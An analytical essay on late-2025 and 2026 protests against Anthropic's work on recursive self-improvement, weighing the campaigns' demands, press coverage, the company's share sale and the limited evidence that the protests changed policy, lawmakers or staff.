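Tadepalli found the Ban RSI protest encouraging in other ways but thought it treated Anthropic as an ally that needed scolding. One sign read "What did METR see?", a joke for people who follow AI evaluations closely. Another, addressed to the company, read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". When a speaker shouted "shut it down!", the crowd cheered, and the speaker hurried back to the microphone to explain that "it" meant RSI.

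Tadepalli explains the gentle tone with a quote from Hu in Michel Justen's report on the protest. Hu said the situation was "conflicting because we actually like these people", whom he considered thoughtful and careful. He added that well-meaning people have often done great damage through naivety or motivated reasoning.

He is right about the inside jokes, because a passer-by can't support a demand that only specialists understand. The sign about the frontier also depends on a promise that nobody has found in writing. But the speaker's correction was sensible. A ban on RSI would leave Anthropic free to sell Claude and train ordinary models, so a crowd calling for the company to close would have misstated the demand. The speaker could have avoided the awkward moment by shouting "ban it" from the start.

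### A hunger strike with conditions

Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November. According to Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, his demands included an end to recursive self-improvement and to all AI training, and that the company spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Anthropic was unlikely to agree to those, but TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reported that Callender listed eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them was met. A much more modest condition was that the company warn its users, who number about 250 million according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), that AI might kill everyone.

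Anthropic could issue such a warning without waiting for a rival, and Callender said he would take his protest to OpenAI next. In these respects his campaign was better designed than the MisAnthropic Statement, which gave the company no way to end the criticism. Callender told Tom's Hardware that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to continue for more than 40 days (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). The serious drawback of such pressure is that giving in invites others to risk their lives for larger demands, so a company's managers have a reason to refuse even a request they might otherwise have granted.

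Most of the movement has not gone this far. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates express and their openness to drastic measures.

### Results

| Action | What its organisers wanted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reichstadter's hunger strike, September 2025 | An immediate end to Anthropic's work on general AI | The company didn't respond and kept building models |
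| Stop the AI Race march, March 2026 | Amodei's public commitment to a pause | In September he called for the whole industry to slow down |
| MisAnthropic Statement | Investors, staff and the public to reject Anthropic's claim to be safe | International coverage; a record share sale |
| Ban RSI protest | A global ban on RSI | International coverage; no ban |
| Stop AI blockade | An end to the race for human-level AI and beyond | A blocked entrance and four arrests |
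| Callender's hunger strike | Any one of eight conditions | Still under way on its tenth day |

The November actions got the most news coverage. Outlets in Brazil, India, Paraguay and the Gulf covered the statement, and AFP and the Guardian covered the protests. Much of this attention probably came from the listing. The march in March drew nearly twice as many people as the Ban RSI protest, which its organisers had planned only a couple of days ahead. This suggests that for a campaign with little time and money, the date may matter more than the size of the crowd.

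The statement had no visible effect on the share sale. Just before the listing, ABC Color's *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura* (2026) reported that Anthropic might charge up to $85 a share, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and that it expected to raise over $64 billion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17.

Neither that fall during the day nor the sale is good evidence for campaigners or Anthropic's supporters about whether the criticism had an effect. The average fall in Brayden King's study of boycotts would be about 50 cents a share at Anthropic's closing price. An effect that small would have been impossible to see, because the price moved by more than $14 between the first trade and the close. Investors had also placed many of their orders before the statement appeared.

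No public evidence shows that the protests changed company policy. Amodei proposed his waiting period for AI-led research on 30 November, 11 days after them. The proposal concerns the same danger as Ban RSI's demand but falls well short of it. The protesters may have encouraged him to go further or publish sooner, but he had already called for a slower pace in September, and Anthropic's October prospectus discussed possible new policies "to keep humans in control of frontier model development". Five months after the 2025 hunger strike, policy moved the other way when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but there is no reason to think the strike caused that either.

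Campaigners can more easily show that they influenced a company when their demand is distinctive. Many people want labs to slow down, so a campaigner can rarely show that one protest persuaded a company to do it. If Anthropic began telling every user that AI might kill everyone, Callender would have a much stronger claim to have influenced the company, because few other people were asking for that.

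Lawmakers' reactions are also hard to connect to the protests. Representative Lori Trahan called for floor preemption on 19 November, but she had been negotiating over federal law for months. Aber Kavas, a New York state senator, spoke at a protest of about 30 people outside the Nasdaq that day. She objected that money was going to AI instead of people, which is not Ban RSI's complaint. A fairer test will come in 2027, when Ban RSI can check whether any bill the new Congress considers would restrict RSI.

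There is even less evidence about how the protests affected staff. Callender says the Anthropic employees he talked to were sympathetic, but people are often polite to a hunger striker outside their office. David Krueger, who runs the AI risk group Evitable, doubted that the protests would influence employees and said some had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". Jasmine Sun's article about anxious employees appeared the day before the protests, so the protests can't have caused that anxiety. Resignations that mention RSI, or questions to managers that repeat a campaign's demands, would be better evidence.

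### How these campaigns go wrong

A campaign against Anthropic may help its rivals. Africanews reported that OpenAI had postponed its own listing until 2027, so investors couldn't buy OpenAI shares on the market instead. Customers and job applicants can move more easily. A campaign could ask those who leave Anthropic over the criticism where they are going. If they mostly choose labs with worse records, the campaign is doing harm by its own standards. It should be careful with sales figures, because some start-ups had already switched to cheaper models by July for reasons unrelated to the statement. It should also watch whether other labs stop describing themselves as safe or publish less about their safety work.

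Opponents of all AI regulation can use the message too. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* quoted the statement's phrase about a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good" and accused CAIS, the Future of Life Institute and other signatories' groups of attempting their own power grab. In August, The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* had already called Anthropic's motives self-serving in order to attack mandatory safety tests and defend open-weight models. But the statement gave such writers a new quotation from prominent safety advocates.

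Campaigners can notice this by searching articles, lobbyists' letters and testimony for their own phrases and checking which bills those phrases are being used against. They can also test their allies. If CAIS asked its signatories to support a law requiring outside evaluations of every large lab, it would soon learn how many want Anthropic regulated and how many just dislike the company. Those who refuse may still be right about Anthropic's conduct, but CAIS shouldn't count their names as support for a bill.

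The public may also see infighting among people worried about AI, as Tadepalli feared reporters would at the Ban RSI protest. The headlines suggest that this was a greater risk for the statement than for the protest. AFP's headline on the protest quoted protesters saying they didn't want to die, and Africanews's headline included their demand for human control. Coverage of the statement focused on the strange alliance behind it, and The Dossier described "two distinct factions" of doomers, one that wants Anthropic to control AI and one that wants to stop it. A few headlines are weak evidence of what readers thought. A campaign could easily test how the public sees it by showing its leaflet or a news report to people who don't follow AI and asking what the protesters want. If they answer that one group of AI experts is angry with another, the campaign should put its demand first and the company's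 name second.
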